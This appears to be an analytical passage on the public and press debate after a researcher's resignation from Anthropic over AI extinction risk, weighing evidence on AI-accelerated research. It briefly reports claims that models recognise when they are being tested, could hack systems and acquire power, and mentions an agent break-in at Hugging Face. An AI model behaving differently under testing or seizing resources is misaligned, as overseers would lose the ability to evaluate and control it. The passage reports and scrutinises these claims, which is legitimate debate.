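Jacobin published more than one view of AI risk. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) came out on the day Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to him. It treated AI as a source of existential risks and called for taking on the industry's concentrated power. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published on September 24, covered the harm AI was already doing. Other left-wing magazines also differed. In The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers to be afraid and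 called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* left aside the question of extinction and focused on why private companies should have so much power over the future.

These writers disagreed about whether AI might kill everyone but wanted broadly similar action on the companies, which gives some support to Merchant's idea that the alarm could be useful to the industry's opponents. O'Connell (2026) took the opposite view in the Irish Times. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, he argued that apocalyptic ideas help sustain the cycle of hype and the industry's demand for investors' money.

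### Sentience, tenure and equity

Bode wrote that Coxon's primary concern was that software had "gone sentient." The Coxon posts that the Associated Press, TechSpot and paddo quoted do not mention sentience. He wrote about systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources," which are claims about abilities. He came closest to discussing sentience in his interview with Mills, where he said that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. Researchers can observe that behavior in what a model writes without deciding whether it feels anything. Merchant made a similar mistake when he defined existential risk as the possibility that AI will become "sentient or semi-sentient" and then exterminate humanity. Many people who fear AI think a system without feelings could be just as dangerous, so proving that AI isn't sentient would not address their concern.

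Accounts of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic vary widely. He had written that he spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic," which is easy to misread. The shortest figure comes from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply to Coxon appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

| Who gave the figure | Time at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report | Three years |
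| Coxon, to Mills | Four months |
| Bode | Four months |
| TechSpot, which has him joining in July 2026 | Ten weeks at most |
| Bremmer, quoted by Osterhout | Six weeks |

Fortune's headline is certainly wrong. Coxon's own figure is consistent with his other statement to Mills, that he left two months short of the six months employees must work before they own any of their stock. If he had joined in July, he would have been nearly four months short. Both statements come from him, though, and the Daily Caller also gave the July date.

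If any of the shorter figures for his tenure is correct, Coxon had little time to learn how Anthropic works, and Bode and Bremmer were right to bring this up. It matters less than they suggested, because he had worked at OpenAI for about three years and the people who confirmed his account had stayed at Anthropic. ABC News called him a former safety researcher, which made him sound like a specialist in the dangers he was describing, but he had worked on making models more capable.

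Axios' headline, that Coxon "gave up his equity," is only loosely accurate. He gave up stock he would have owned two months later, and he still has equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," which is true of Anthropic, but someone could argue that frightening talk about AI raises OpenAI's value too. It seems unlikely that he was trying to promote OpenAI's stock, though, since he had just told millions of people that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Bode wrote that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune." That is possible for someone with three years at OpenAI, but Bode gave no figure.

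### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Bode also listed recursive self-improvement among the claims he called documentably false. Coxon had written that the companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, which was a claim about where they were heading. Two reports published that autumn reached different conclusions about whether AI already helps to build better AI.

The stronger evidence that it does comes from METR, which got access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration,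 so it was not simply repeating the company's account. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself a few weeks earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate by its internal measure. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have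 meant something looser by the term, or things may have changed since October.

Both reports could be correct. They cover different companies and rely on different measures, and Anthropic may use its models more heavily in research. Each company also had reasons to like its result. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress appeals to investors. For Google, a steady pace gives regulators less reason to step in. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the question more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Models can evidently speed researchers up a good deal without being able to replace them.

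Bode wrote before any of these reports came out. On the evidence available by December, "documentably false" is wrong about Anthropic, where an outside evaluator found a substantial speed-up and attributed most of it to AI. He would have a stronger case for doubting a runaway process. If AI doubled the pace of research and then helped no further, two years of progress would take one year from then on, but the pace would stop rising. The explosion that Coxon and Hubinger fear would require each improvement to make the next one come faster. METR's estimate is compatible with both a single jump and an explosion.

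Even a runaway process would not by itself mean extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has to argue that very capable systems will arrive, that companies will deploy them or fail to contain them, that the systems will act against people, and that nobody will be able to stop them. METR's measurements concern only how soon the first might happen. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) makes this point about forecasts in general, arguing that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that they will defeat every safeguard and eliminate humanity by then, and that each step needs its own argument.

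The pace does affect the risk indirectly because, according to Hubinger, Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. If capable systems arrive in half the time, researchers have half as long to find a plan, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much. By the same reasoning, Google DeepMind's report is mildly reassuring about how much time is left, but it doesn't address whether anyone will use that time well. Someone could accept METR's estimate and still agree with Merchant that AI won't kill everyone. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous," but measuring research speed can't show that the claim is preposterous or that Hubinger's 10% is right.

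### The press on its own coverage

Some journalists were uneasy about the coverage as it happened. Linehan (2026), the Irish Times' media columnist, wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that it left readers "uncomfortably short on answers." In Fortune, Lichtenberg in effect warned that the press might be amplifying a claim because everyone else was, though Fortune itself had published the false headline about Coxon's three years at Anthropic that same morning.

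Philip Ball made a sharper complaint in *Prospect* in October. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that reporters had hardly questioned where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He quoted Emily Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle." The *Newsnight* interview is a good example, since Derbyshire reacted with astonishment instead of asking the obvious next question of how anyone arrives at a figure like 10%. Ball weakened his case by calling Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers." That is fair to Coxon, but Hubinger runs the research he was talking about. Knowing how a system works also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, an objection that would apply to Hinton as much as to Coxon.

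The Columbia Journalism Review was more critical of the industry's own podcasts, which had discussed recursive self-improvement and swarms of AI agents for years before most Americans heard of either. Dwarkesh Patel, whose show has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by comparing the agents' system for messaging one another to Philip II of Macedon assembling his army. The magazine found him less interested in the public's alarm or the legal questions. The hosts of *All-In* spent their time on who might be behind Coxon. Newspapers at least asked other scientists about Coxon's claim, though they seldom pressed those scientists on it.

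The public seems to have wanted regulation regardless of what it thought of the extinction argument. A Quinnipiac poll that September found that 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Crediting Coxon with this would be a mistake, because one poll can't show a change in opinion and people already had plenty of other reasons to distrust AI companies. Safety standards are also easy to favor when nobody has said what they would contain. Someone who expected AI to end the world and someone worried about a chatbot giving her son medical advice could both have answered yes.
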